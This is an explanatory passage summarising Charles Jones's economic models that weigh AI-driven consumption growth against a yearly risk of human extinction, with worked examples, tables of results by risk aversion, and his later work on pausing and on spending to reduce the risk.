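Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Charles Jones, who also devised the research equation behind most models of the AI loop, supposes that society can run an advanced AI for T years. Each year raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability of extinction δ (unrelated to the δ in his research equation). Expected welfare is then proportional to

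e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption at the start and u(c) is the benefit a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the stopping rule

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. Society should run the AI until v reaches g/δ.

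Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, the growth is worth 10% of consumption and the expected loss from the risk is 2% × 6, or 12%. The net return is negative, so society should not run the AI at all, however capable it would become. If the risk is 1%, the loss is 6% and society should start running it. The threshold is a risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration.

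How long to continue depends on the parameter γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, so a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable if it brings enough growth. When γ is above 1, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit. With γ = 2, for example, v is 7c − 1 if today's average consumption is set to 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

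The same formula implies that rich and poor people would disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than about 0.8%.

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk of extinction. On Jones's scale, the benefit of life is then 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, it would be worth accepting a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction to reach that maximum. But in Jones's model consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

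Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk worth taking if AI halved the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Longer lives change this maximum risk far more than higher consumption does.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
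| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

An extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does, so longer lives can compensate for a larger risk of death. Giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, but with longer lives it rose from 30% to 91%.

These high figures depend on how one values survival. Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. Jones notes that this view could justify lower limits.

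The basic model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. An extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, considers pauses before deployment. After an error in its code was corrected in August 2025, the paper found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Society could also spend money to reduce the risk. In the example with 10% growth, cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would change the initial net return from −2% of consumption to +4%, without any change in the AI's capability. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger lay within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the paper's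 scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said he didn't know the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".
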